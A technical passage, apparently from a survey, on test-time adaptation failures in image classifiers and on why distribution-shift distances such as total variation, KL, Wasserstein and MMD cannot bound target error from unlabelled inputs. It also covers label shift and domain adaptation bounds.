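Adaptation reduced the mild skew at hospital 4, but at hospital 5 the adapted model missed every tumour. Across all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised mean balanced accuracy from 87.4% to 87.9%, even though balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, on a substantial fraction of the pairs.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, found a similar displacement in individual images. They measured the distance from each image's features to the final layer's weights for each class. The features of misclassified images were closer to the wrong class's weights than to the right class's, and the gap widened as they added more noise or snow to the images. Training on pseudo-labels from such a model reinforces the displacement.

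To counter the skew, Nielen and colleagues weight each image by 1/(K·P), where K is the number of classes and P is the share of images that the model puts in that image's predicted class. At hospital 5, an image predicted as normal starts with a weight of 0.59 and one predicted as a tumour with 3.33. Mean balanced accuracy across the hospital pairs rose to 96.5%, with no collapses. These tissue images are split about evenly between the classes, however. In breast screening, where cancers are rare, correct predictions would be heavily skewed, and the same formula would give the few predicted cancers very large weights. It isn't possible to tell from the predictions alone whether a skew comes from merged classes or from the real mix of patients.

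### Early gains that reverse

Adaptation can also help at first and do harm later. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues ran Tent for 50,000 steps on several collections of corrupted ImageNet pictures in *The Entropy Enigma* (2024). Accuracy rose and then fell, and the turning point differed between datasets, so a sensible number of steps for one shift can be too many for another.

They tracked two properties of the features, using 16 broad classes. The first was how tightly the images clustered. In more than 98% of cases, the clusters tightened both while accuracy rose and while it fell, so tight clusters, which entropy minimisation favours, did not show that the model was still improving. The second was the distance between the centres of these clusters and the average features of each class in clean images. This distance hardly changed while accuracy rose, then grew as accuracy fell. During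 the fall, the change in distance had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in accuracy.

In this case, distance from the source does track harm, but the updates create that distance, since the test images stay the same throughout. Measuring it also requires clean, labelled images, which many deployed systems don't have.

Guha Majumdar and Saha looked for a similar decline in a stream of 256 batches, without resetting the model. The stream cycled through six corruptions at the highest severity, in blocks of 32 batches, so Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice. Tent's accuracy was 74.4% and then 76.4% on the noise, and 86.5% and then 86.7% on the blur. Replacing the normalisation statistics gave identical results both times, as expected, because this method recomputes them for every batch. The Tent result is reassuring for a stream of this length, but 256 updates are far fewer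 than 50,000, and the stream contained no long runs of a single class.

### Harm under mild corruption

In Guha Majumdar and Saha's main experiment, adaptation was most dangerous when the shift was small. Tent's average gain over the unadapted network grew from 4.0 points at severity 1 to 24.9 at severity 5. On the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 67.0%. The six conditions in which Tent raised the error were brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The other two methods also raised the error in fog at severity 2.

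The losses were small. In the mildest brightness condition, Tent lost 1.14 points and updating the batch statistics alone lost 0.79, so most of the loss probably came from the batch statistics rather than entropy minimisation.

EATA did almost nothing beyond replacing those statistics, and its accuracy differed from that of the simpler method by 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to its filtering of images, and the threshold they chose makes that explanation very likely. Their version skips any image whose predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average. If that average is even across ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 0.32, so the image is skipped. With 1,000 classes, the similarity is 0.03 and the image is kept. The inactivity is therefore better evidence about this setting than about EATA in general.

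Ariq and colleagues obtained the same pattern with a different network, in runs they used as a diagnostic for a certificate that rejected every update, good or bad. They adapted a copy of the network with Tent on 30% of the images and measured the error on a separate half of them. The network's error on clean images was 5.6%. Each cell below gives the error before and after adaptation, averaged over three orderings of the images:

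| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.6% → 12.0% | 61.6% → 22.0% | 74.2% → 27.7% |
| Defocus blur | 5.8% → 6.7% | 12.8% → 7.4% | 54.1% → 12.7% |
| Fog | 5.8% → 6.9% | 9.2% → 8.8% | 31.9% → 16.5% |

Adaptation raised the error by more than one point in three of the 27 runs in the table, all under blur or fog at severity 1. It did not do so in any of nine further runs on ImageNet-C at severity 5.

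A plausible explanation is that adaptation always adds a little error, because batch statistics are noisy, and removes an amount that depends on how much error the corruption caused. Under the mildest blur, the unadapted network was only 0.2 points worse than on clean images, so there was almost nothing to recover. Under the mildest Gaussian noise, it was 16 points worse, and Tent helped. The unadapted error explains the harm better than the severity level does, but measuring it requires labels.

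These results rule out a policy of refusing to adapt when the shift is large. That policy would have blocked the most useful update under defocus blur, which removed 41 points of error, and allowed the one that did harm. The reverse policy, adapting only under large shifts, is no safer. Under severe fog on ImageNet-C, adaptation led to collapse in Nielen and colleagues' experiment but cut the error from 78.0% to 45.8% in Ariq and colleagues'. Both experiments used the same corruption at the same severity, but their settings differed. Among other differences, Nielen and colleagues' network normalised features within each image, while Ariq and colleagues' used batch statistics.

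Shift size could still limit the error of the adapted model, even though it doesn't predict whether the update helps. Within each corruption in the table, the error after adaptation increases with severity. But severity is only a setting in the program that degrades the images, and level 1 means something different for noise than for fog. Testing whether larger shifts permit larger errors requires measuring the distance between the source and target distributions.

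## What the size of a shift measures

Researchers measure the distance between two distributions in several ways, and which of two shifts is larger can depend on the measure. Four measures are common in this field: total variation, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). All four can compare inputs without labels. Below, P is the source distribution of inputs and Q is the target distribution.

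Three of the four (all but KL) are integral probability metrics, a family that Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) analysed in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*. They have the form

d(P, Q) = max over f in F of | E_P[f(X)] − E_Q[f(X)] |.

Each of these distances compares the averages of functions of the input under the two distributions. The distance d is the largest difference in average for any function in a collection F, and the three metrics differ only in which functions F contains. A model's expected loss at each input is a function of the input, and under covariate shift its average is the model's risk. If F contains that function, the risk can't change by more than d. It may change by much less, because d is set by the function in F whose average changes most.

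### Total variation and KL divergence

Total variation allows every function with values between 0 and 1. (Sriperumbudur and colleagues allow −1 to 1, which doubles the result.) It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. With finitely many inputs, this is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|.

In the two-state example, both frequencies change by 0.6, so the total variation is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. The maximum is 1, which occurs when the distributions do not overlap.

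KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i).

For the two-state example, KL(Q‖P) = 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4 = 0.832. Swapping P and Q gives the same number only because the example is symmetric. If the target contained only X = 1, KL(Q‖P) would be ln 5 ≈ 1.61, while KL(P‖Q) would be infinite because the source contains an input that the target would never produce.

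Total variation is easy to estimate when there are only two possible inputs, because one only has to count how often each occurs. It is harder to estimate for photographs, because almost no photograph occurs twice. Two samples of 1,000 pictures from the same camera have no picture in common, so the formula gives a distance of 1 when applied to the sample frequencies, although the true distance is 0. Sriperumbudur and colleagues explain that more data does not fix this and that a reliable estimate requires some restriction on the distributions.

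KL divergence has a similar problem with rare inputs. Suppose an input makes up 1% of the target but never appears among 10,000 source examples. It adds 0.046 to KL(Q‖P) if its source probability is 1 in 10,000, but makes the divergence infinite if that probability is zero. Both probabilities are consistent with the sample, so the sample can't provide the finite upper bound on the divergence that a certificate would need.

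Samples also give only weak lower limits on the KL divergence between two distributions. McAllester and Stratos proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) that, without assumptions about the distributions, N samples can't guarantee a lower limit above ln N, even if one of the distributions is known exactly. With 10,000 samples, the guaranteed limit can't exceed about 9.2.

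### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. Equivalently, F contains the functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between inputs. In the two-state example, 0.6 of the probability has to move from 0 to 1, so the distance is 0.6. Recording the second input as 10 instead of 1 would make the distance 6. The result therefore depends on having a sensible distance between inputs. Pixel-by-pixel distance between images is often a poor choice, because moving a picket fence slightly to the left changes many pixels but not what the image shows.

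Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance can be estimated consistently from samples when the inputs lie in a bounded region, but an accurate estimate can require an enormous number of them. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the error for inputs with d > 2 dimensions shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions, and image networks commonly have hundreds of features. In simulations by the same researchers, with 250 samples from each distribution, the estimate was badly biased in high dimensions. The distance that Schneider and colleagues compared with accuracy avoids most of this difficulty because it uses only the normalisation statistics.

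### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The number γ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Every kernel has a corresponding rule that turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), possibly infinitely long, so that k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′).

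A kernel also has its own function space. It consists of the functions one can build by adding weighted similarities to chosen inputs,

f(x) = a₁k(x₁, x) + a₂k(x₂, x) + …,

together with the limits of such sums. Each function has a norm, which grows with the function's size and with how sharply it varies between inputs that the kernel scores as similar. For MMD, F contains the functions with norm at most 1. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) show in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* that the largest gap is then the distance between the average feature vectors:

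MMD(P, Q) = ‖ E_P[φ(X)] − E_Q[φ(X)] ‖.

Nobody has to write out the feature vectors, because the square of this distance needs only similarities:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(X, Z)],

where X and X′ are independent source inputs, and Z and Z′ are independent target inputs. This is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between them.

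The simplest kernel for the two-state example is 1 for equal inputs and 0 for unequal ones. Its feature vectors are (1, 0) for X = 0 and (0, 1) for X = 1, so the averages are (0.8, 0.2) for the source and (0.2, 0.8) for the target. The difference is (−0.6, 0.6), and its length is 0.6 × √2 = 0.849. Ariq and colleagues repeatedly drew 10,000 inputs from each distribution and obtained an average length of 0.848.

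An MMD value is hard to interpret without knowing the kernel. Multiplying every similarity by 4 doubles the MMD, even though the data are the same. With some kernels, the MMD can also be zero for distributions that differ. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

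A small example shows how the four measures behave without overlap. Suppose that every source input is the number 0 and every target input is the number r. The last column uses a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1:

| r | Total variation | KL divergence | Wasserstein-1 | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Infinite | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite | 1 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1 | Infinite | 10 | 1.41 |

Total variation and KL divergence each take the same value for a tiny displacement as for a large one. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky et al., 2017) uses a similar example, with parallel line segments, to motivate training image generators with the Wasserstein distance. MMD does increase with the distance between the points, but with this kernel it levels off near √2, and a different γ would shift the range of distances over which it is informative.

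### One shift and three prediction rules

In the two-state example, the same shift has three quite different effects:

| Rule | Error when X = 0 | Error when X = 1 | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2% | 98% | 21.2% | 78.8% |
| Always 1 | 98% | 2% | 78.8% | 21.2% |
| Copy X | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The total variation is 0.6 and the MMD is 0.849 in every row, since neither depends on the rule. The shift moves 0.6 of the probability from X = 0 to X = 1, so the change in a rule's error is

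0.6 × (error when X = 1 − error when X = 0).

The distance supplies only the 0.6. It leaves out the direction of the shift and how much the rule's loss depends on what shifted. "Copy X" is equally reliable on both inputs, so its bracket is zero and no change in their frequencies can hurt it. "Always 0" is close to the worst case, because it loses 57.6 points and total variation allows a change of at most 60.

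Swapping the source and target doesn't change any of the four measures, but "always 0" then gains 57.6 points. The signs in the difference vector (−0.6, 0.6) show the direction of the shift, and MMD discards them by taking the vector's length. Under covariate shift, labelled source examples also reveal the two errors in the bracket. Someone with the difference vector and those two errors could calculate the change in error exactly, but the size of the shift alone isn't enough.

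### How many inputs an MMD estimate needs

The dimension of the inputs does not affect the rate at which an MMD estimate improves. With a bounded kernel the error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. For a guarantee, one has to add a sampling radius to the estimate, to cover the difference between the samples and the distributions. With m source inputs, n target inputs and a kernel no larger than 1, the radius that Ariq and colleagues use is

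(1/√m + 1/√n) × (1 + √(2 ln(2/δ))).

The true MMD is within this radius of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. The 1 in the second factor accounts for the ordinary error of an average, and the square root accounts for unlucky samples.

For δ = 0.025 the second factor is 3.96. With 10,000 inputs on each side, the radius is about 0.08, which is small compared with the distance of 0.849 in the two-state example. With a target batch of 64, the radius is about 0.53. An estimate of 0.3 from such a batch is compatible with any true distance between 0 and 0.83, so there could be no shift or one almost as large as in the two-state example. More source data hardly helps, because the radius stays near 0.5 no matter how many more source images the developer stores.

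*MMD-Balls as Credal Sets* (Ariq, 2026) uses a smaller radius, √(2 ln(2/δ) / min(m, n)), which comes to 0.03 and 0.37 in these two cases. But its proof takes a limit on the error in the squared MMD and applies it to the MMD itself, which can understate the error when the MMD is small. For example, if the true MMD is zero, an error of 0.03 in the squared MMD is an error of 0.17 in the MMD.

The larger radius is often pessimistic. In the two-state target, the share of ones in a batch of 64 typically differs from the true frequency by about 0.05, which changes the MMD by about 0.07. The formula gives 0.53 because it has to hold with probability at least 97.5% for every pair of distributions. Gretton and colleagues describe their own limits of this kind as rather conservative for the same reason.

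Collecting 10,000 target inputs takes 157 batches of 64, which is awkward for online adaptation because Tent updates the model after each batch. The fog may have lifted by then, and the pooled images would describe a mixture of conditions instead of the current one. The formula also assumes independent draws, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 64 of them contain much less information than 64 separate photographs.

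Even a precise MMD estimate leaves some differences undetected. Gretton and colleagues construct an example by drawing 10,000 items (photographs, say) from a distribution and defining a second distribution that returns one of those items at random each time. A sample of 100 from the second distribution has no repeats about 60% of the time, and it then looks exactly like 100 new photographs. The total variation between the two distributions is 1, because the second puts all its probability on 10,000 particular photographs, yet the MMD is typically no more than 0.01. MMD is easier to estimate than total variation because it gives little weight to such fine differences. They could still affect a model whose loss varied sharply from one photograph to the next, so any bound based on MMD has to exclude that kind of loss by assumption.

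### Distances between features

Researchers often apply the kernel to a network's features instead of the pixels, so the distance depends on the network as well as the data. If adaptation changes the features, distances measured before and after an update are not on the same scale. The sampling radius also requires a kernel chosen independently of the inputs, so researchers need fresh inputs to measure the distance after a network adapts to a batch.

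An encoder, the part of a network that produces the features, can reduce the distance to zero. If it maps every input to the same point, all similarities are 1 and the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for any source and target. In the two-state example, a classifier that receives only this point must always give the same answer. The better answer on the source is 0, which is wrong on 78.8% of the target. The encoder has also turned a covariate shift into a conditional one, because the probability of label 1 given the feature is 21.2% in the source and 78.8% in the target. Pulling source and target features together, as part of FOA's proxy loss does, therefore helps only if the features keep the information that predicts the label.

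The scale of the distance can also mislead. In experiments with corrupted photographs, Ariq and colleagues sorted the features into 32 clusters and compared how often each cluster occurred. They describe the features as moving almost entirely under corruption, yet the average MMD estimate was only 0.28, partly because of the number of clusters. If the source were spread evenly over 16 clusters and the target over the other 16, the total variation would be 1, but the MMD with the equal-or-unequal kernel would be only 0.35. The two-state shift has a larger MMD, 0.849, even though its distributions overlap.

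A visible change can also be irrelevant to the label. Suppose every source image in the two-state example has a grey border and every target image has a blue one, while X keeps its source frequencies. The total variation is now 1, the KL divergence is infinite and the MMD is 1.17, all larger than for the original shift. Yet any rule that ignores the border has the same error rate as before, so "always 0" stays at 21.2%. A network that relies on the border could fail badly under the same shift.

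## Why unlabelled inputs alone cannot bound the error

The reverse of the blue-border example is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a guaranteed bound on the error. If the labels change but the inputs don't, almost every prediction can become wrong while the distance between the input distributions is zero.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A procedure for limiting the target error receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, but no target labels.
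2. Two targets can have the same distribution of inputs and opposite labels.
3. A guarantee has to hold for every target that the assumptions allow.

Two such targets produce the same data, so the procedure returns any given limit equally often for both. A limit valid for both must therefore be at least as high as the larger error.

If nothing restricts the labels, the true label of every target input could differ from the model's prediction, making the error 100%. An upper bound that holds with 95% probability must therefore equal 100% at least 95% of the time, even when the model is nearly perfect on the target, because the unlabelled inputs can be the same in both cases. More data doesn't help, since the argument holds even with unlimited source examples and target inputs. Statisticians call the target error unidentifiable, meaning that even complete knowledge of the observable distributions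 leaves more than one possible value.

Ariq and colleagues give a two-line proof that unlabelled inputs cannot provide a useful upper bound on a closely related quantity, the total variation between the source and target label probabilities at each input, averaged over the target inputs. Suppose every source label is 0, and consider two targets with the same inputs as the source. Every label is 0 in the first target and 1 in the second. The average is 0 for the first target and 1 for the second, but no procedure can tell them apart from their unlabelled inputs. Although the proof is about the change in labels, the same example applies to error, because a model that always predicts 0 is always right on the first target and always wrong on the second.

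In the two-state example, the inputs can keep their source frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 while the label differs from the input 98% of the time instead of 2%. Total variation, KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance and MMD between the source and target inputs are then all zero, but the error of "copy X" rises from 2% to 98%. So the function B from the first section, which takes the source risk and the size of the shift, would have to return at least 98% for a source risk of 2% and a shift of zero.

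The same change makes a helpful update harmful. Replacing "always 0" with "copy X" lowers the error from 21.2% to 2% on the source, but raises it from 78.8% to 98% after the flip.

A limit on the label change would solve the problem. If the average difference in label probabilities is at most η, that difference can add at most η to the error, on top of any effect of the inputs. In the flipped example, the difference is 0.96 and the error rises by the same amount. But unlabelled inputs can't provide this limit, so someone has to assume a value for η or collect labels.

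### Estimating accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a model's accuracy is, in general, no easier than working out the labels. Given the full source distribution and the full distribution of target inputs, one can determine the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if the assumptions leave a single possible set of label probabilities.

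If only one set of label probabilities is possible, a classifier's accuracy can be calculated. If two sets are possible, the same data are compatible with two different accuracies for some classifier. One such classifier predicts 0 wherever the first set gives label 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever the first set gives it a lower probability. Its error is higher under the first set at every input where the two sets differ.

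The theorem concerns all classifiers at once, so its conclusion need not hold for a particular one. Suppose the two inputs are equally common, and label 1 has a probability of 10% at one and 30% at the other, but nobody knows which is which. A classifier that always predicts 0 is wrong 20% of the time in either case, while one that copies X is wrong either 40% or 60% of the time, depending on which input has the higher probability.

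The same problem also affects methods that return a set of labels for each input and are meant to include the true label, say, 90% of the time for every class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar construction for these methods, using two targets with the same inputs. In one target, a class occurs in a region where it is absent in the other. Sets that are valid for the first target have to include that class in the region, but those inclusions are spurious for the second.

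### Covariate shift and missing inputs

The covariate shift assumption rules out the flip because it requires each input's label probabilities to stay the same. When the source contains both inputs, as in the two-state example, this determines the target error. But the assumption does not restrict the labels of inputs that never occur in the source. If the source contained only X = 0, the error of "copy X" on the original target could be anything from 0.4% to 80.4%, because 80% of the target inputs would be new.

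Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed that unlabelled inputs can fail to bound the error even when the two distributions look almost identical. A version of their construction uses 200 points in a row. The source contains the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains the even-numbered ones. If distance is measured by comparing the probability each distribution puts on any interval, the two differ by at most 1 in 100. Covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are, since no point occurs in both distributions. The even-numbered points could therefore all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and any classifier's error rates on the target in these two cases add up to 100%.

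From this they prove that, for any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, there are target labels for which the algorithm produces a classifier with at least 50% error at least half the time, even though covariate shift holds and the distance is tiny. They prove the same when the distance is large but some simple rule has low error on both distributions. Earlier work had shown that a small distance and such a rule are together enough, but confirming that the rule exists requires target labels.

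Photographs are much like the odd and even points. Almost no photograph occurs twice, so nearly any set of target labels is compatible with covariate shift. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, the covariate shift assumption helps only if the same inputs recur. In practice people also assume that similar inputs have similar labels, and much of what they infer about the target labels depends on this extra assumption.

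*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) bounds the error of a method that gives each target input the label of the nearest source example. The bound requires covariate shift, enough source data wherever the target has data, and labels that rarely change between neighbouring inputs. Even then, one term in the bound shrinks only like m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of source examples and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving that term takes 2,048 times as much source data.

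### Bounded density ratios

The missing requirement is overlap, meaning that the source must produce every target input often enough. When it does, importance weighting can recover the target risk under covariate shift:

target risk = E_source[ w(X) · loss(h(X), Y) ], with w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

Each source example has weight w, the probability of its input in the target divided by its probability in the source. In the two-state example, w is 0.25 for X = 0 and 4 for X = 1. "Always 0" makes errors with X = 0 on 1.6% of all source cases and errors with X = 1 on 19.6%, so its target risk is 0.25 × 0.016 + 4 × 0.196 = 0.788, as before.

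If the weights never exceed W, the target risk can't exceed W times the source risk. The size of a shift can therefore bound the error, because W measures the shift using only the inputs. For W = 4, the bound on "copy X" is 8%, and its actual target error is 2%. Adding the total variation of 0.6 to its source risk would give 62%. For "always 0" the bound is 84.8%, slightly worse than the 81.2% from total variation. The multiplicative bound works best for models with very low source error. Label noise sets a minimum for that error, and with 2% noise the bound reaches 100% once W is 50.

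Small overlap also makes weighted averages noisy. With weights up to 4 and 10,000 source examples, Hoeffding's inequality adds 4.9 percentage points to a 95% confidence limit. Keeping the addition that small with weights up to 100 takes 6.25 million examples. Inequalities that use the variance can add less, but a few heavily weighted examples will still dominate the average.

Developers also have to estimate the weights. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* proposes estimating the ratio of the two densities directly, rather than estimating each density and dividing, because density estimation is hard in high dimensions. A certificate would still have to allow for errors in the estimated ratio. Samples also can't establish the true ratio's maximum, because unseen inputs cause the same problem as they do for KL divergence.

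Even a known limit on the ratio doesn't make it easy to learn a good model. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, considered targets in which no input is more than twice as common as in the source. They also let the learner know a very simple class of rules that contains a perfect one for the target. For some such classes, the total number of source and target examples must still be at least

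√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| ),

where ε is the permitted error, δ the permitted probability of failure and |X| the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, with ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 10¹⁵ examples. The result doesn't contradict the limit of W times the source risk, which evaluates a model that someone already has. Finding a model with a low source risk in the first place can be the hard part, because in this setting the simple class need not contain a good rule for the source.

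Computation can be a further obstacle. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies learners that may reject a target instead of returning a classifier. For linear rules in d dimensions and normally distributed source inputs, it shows that the computation needed by algorithms that use the data only through averages grows at least like d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess error.

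Reweighting can also select a much worse model if the covariate shift assumption fails. The following example adds specific numbers to one from Ben-David and colleagues. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. Every target input lies above 0.9. The model must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for every target input. Weighted training counts only the source examples above 0.9, so it moves the threshold to 1 and the model predicts 1 for every target input. If the target labels are 1, as covariate shift implies, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to 0%. If the unlabelled data are the same but the target labels are 0, reweighting raises the error from 0% to 100%.

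### Label shift

In diagnosis, label shift is often the more natural assumption, because diseases cause symptoms and an outbreak changes how many people are ill more than it changes what the illness looks like. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, and the problem is to work out how many are really ill.

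Under label shift, the classifier flags the same fraction of ill patients as before (t) and the same fraction of healthy ones (f). If q is the new share of ill patients, then

share flagged = q·t + (1 − q)·f, so q = (share flagged − f) / (t − f).

Suppose the classifier flags 60% of ill patients (t) and 0.04% of healthy ones (f). Then q, the share of patients who are ill, is 8.3%, well above the 5% that the classifier flags. The error rate, q(1 − t) + (1 − q)f, has risen from 0.08% to 3.3%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) extends this formula to populations whose groups each have their own change in class frequencies.

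With more than two classes, the calculation inverts the confusion matrix, which records how often each true class receives each prediction. Lipton and colleagues require every target class to occur in the source and the matrix to be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible when t and f differ. Developers can check invertibility on labelled source data. "Always 0" fails the check because it never flags anyone, so t and f are both 0. A weak classifier passes but magnifies sampling errors. If t is 55% and f is 45%, a one-point error in the share flagged becomes a ten-point error in q.

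Label shift and covariate shift can give different answers for the same data. Garg and colleagues show this with overlapping bell curves, and the two-state example shows it too. Suppose someone has the usual source and sees that X = 1 now makes up 80% of the inputs. Under label shift, class 1 must make up 86.5% of the target. The errors are:

| Assumption | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copy X |
|---|---|---|---|
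| Covariate shift | 78.8% | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| Label shift | 86.5% | 13.5% | 6.6% |
| None | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

Garg and colleagues make the stronger claim that the same assumption gives the higher error for every classifier. That can't be right, because reversing all of a classifier's predictions also reverses which assumption gives the higher error, as the columns for "always 0" and "always 1" show. Their conclusion needs only one classifier whose error differs between the two assumptions.

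Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the label shift assumption is false. If X = 1 made up 99% of the target, the formula would give class 1 an impossible frequency of 107%. At 80%, there is no contradiction. Unlabelled data provide no comparable check for covariate shift. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives the target risk under covariate shift even when some source labels are missing, but notes that the observable data can't directly test that assumption.

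The label shift assumption fails when the appearance of a class changes. The mammogram system that Kelly and colleagues studied flagged more women when the images came from a newer scanner. Someone who assumed label shift would have attributed the extra flags to extra cancers.

### From inputs to features

Raw images rarely overlap, but the features that a network computes from them overlap more because they discard detail. Once that detail is lost, covariate shift may no longer hold, as happened when an encoder mapped both inputs of the two-state example to one point. The probability of a label given a feature is an average over all the inputs that share the feature, weighted by how common each input is, so it can change when those frequencies change.

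An encoder prevents such a change for every pair of distributions only if it maps different inputs to different features. Ariq and colleagues saw this problem when corruption changed the label frequencies in their 32 feature clusters.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the distance between source and target features is the same whether a network classifies the target perfectly or gets every label wrong. Each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. A network that keeps only the second coordinate can classify both distributions perfectly. One that keeps only the first can also classify the source perfectly, by reversing the sign, but it then gets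 every target label wrong. Both networks have zero source error and zero distance between source and target features.

Aligning the features can create such a failure where none existed. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half, and target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A rule that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is right everywhere. Shifting both intervals onto the same one reduces the distance between the input distributions to zero, but the labels are then opposite at every point, so a rule with no errors on the source is always wrong on the target. Recomputing normalisation statistics has the same effect here, because subtracting each distribution's mean puts both intervals between −1/2 and 1/2.

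Johansson and colleagues derive a bound that separates these difficulties. The bound is the sum of the reweighted source loss, a term for target features in regions where the source has little data, and a term for the information that the encoder lost. Developers can estimate the second term without target labels, but not the third.

### Shifts that nobody designed

All these counterexamples depend on labels chosen to defeat the model, and real labels aren't chosen that way. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) object in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that if the true labels were the worst possible ones, models would have an accuracy of exactly 0% after a shift, which never happens. A bound that allows for such labels therefore guards against a case that no hospital will encounter.

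The objection is good, but it replaces the worst case with a claim about which shifts occur, and someone has to state and test that claim. Rosenfeld and Garg do both. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target. They assume that, from source to target, the model's disagreement with the critic increases at least as much as its disagreement with the true labels. Under this assumption, the model's source error plus the increase in its disagreement with the critic, with an allowance for sampling, is an upper limit on its target error.

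They used target labels to check the assumption afterwards. They confirmed it with high probability on more than half of their datasets and never found strong evidence against it. The bound was violated in a few cases, all with networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable. They had expected problems with these networks because such training also limits how far a critic can disagree with the network.

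The flipped two-state example violates the assumption in a way that can't be detected from the inputs. The source and target inputs have the same distribution, so every critic disagrees with "copy X" equally often on both. Apart from sampling error, the limit is 2%, while the true error is 98%. A small set of labelled target examples would be enough to reveal the problem, since "copy X" would get about 98 of 100 wrong. A later section covers audits that use target labels in this way.

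Another response to the worst case is to average over possible shifts. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assign a probability to each combination of source, target and correct labelling, and judge a learner by its average target risk. They also prove a lower limit on any learner's risk, set by the uncertainty about target labels that remains after the learner has seen the data. If the flipped target has a probability of 1%, "copy X" has an average error of about 3%, while at 50% every rule has an average error of 50%. The unlabelled inputs are the same with and without the flip, so they can't help to choose between these probabilities.

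### Useful estimates without a guarantee

A method for estimating accuracy can work well on most shifts without any guaranteed limit on its error for a new one. Garg and colleagues estimated accuracy from a model's confidence on unlabelled images. Their estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, but by 18.3 points on a benchmark where familiar categories contained unfamiliar kinds of object. Both results are consistent with their impossibility theorem, which rules out a method that works for every shift but not one that works for many.

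Users can't tell from the estimate which kind of shift they have. Rosenfeld and Garg found that earlier estimators usually overstated accuracy, and by more as the true accuracy fell. A hospital could still use such an estimate to decide which scanner's images to label first, but it couldn't treat the number as an upper limit on the error.

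## Bounds from domain adaptation theory

In domain adaptation, an older problem than TTA, a learner can train on labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs for as long as necessary before making predictions. The best-known bound in this field comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). It is compatible with the impossibility argument because it adds a term for the labels to the measured distance, and that term can't be computed from unlabelled inputs.

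### Deriving the bound

Let H be a collection of classifiers that predict 0 or 1, chosen before anyone sees the data. A classifier h has error ε_S(h) on the source and ε_T(h) on the target. Two classifiers h and h′ disagree on a share ε_S(h, h′) of source inputs and a share ε_T(h, h′) of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these shares for any pair in H:

d = 2 · max | ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′) |.

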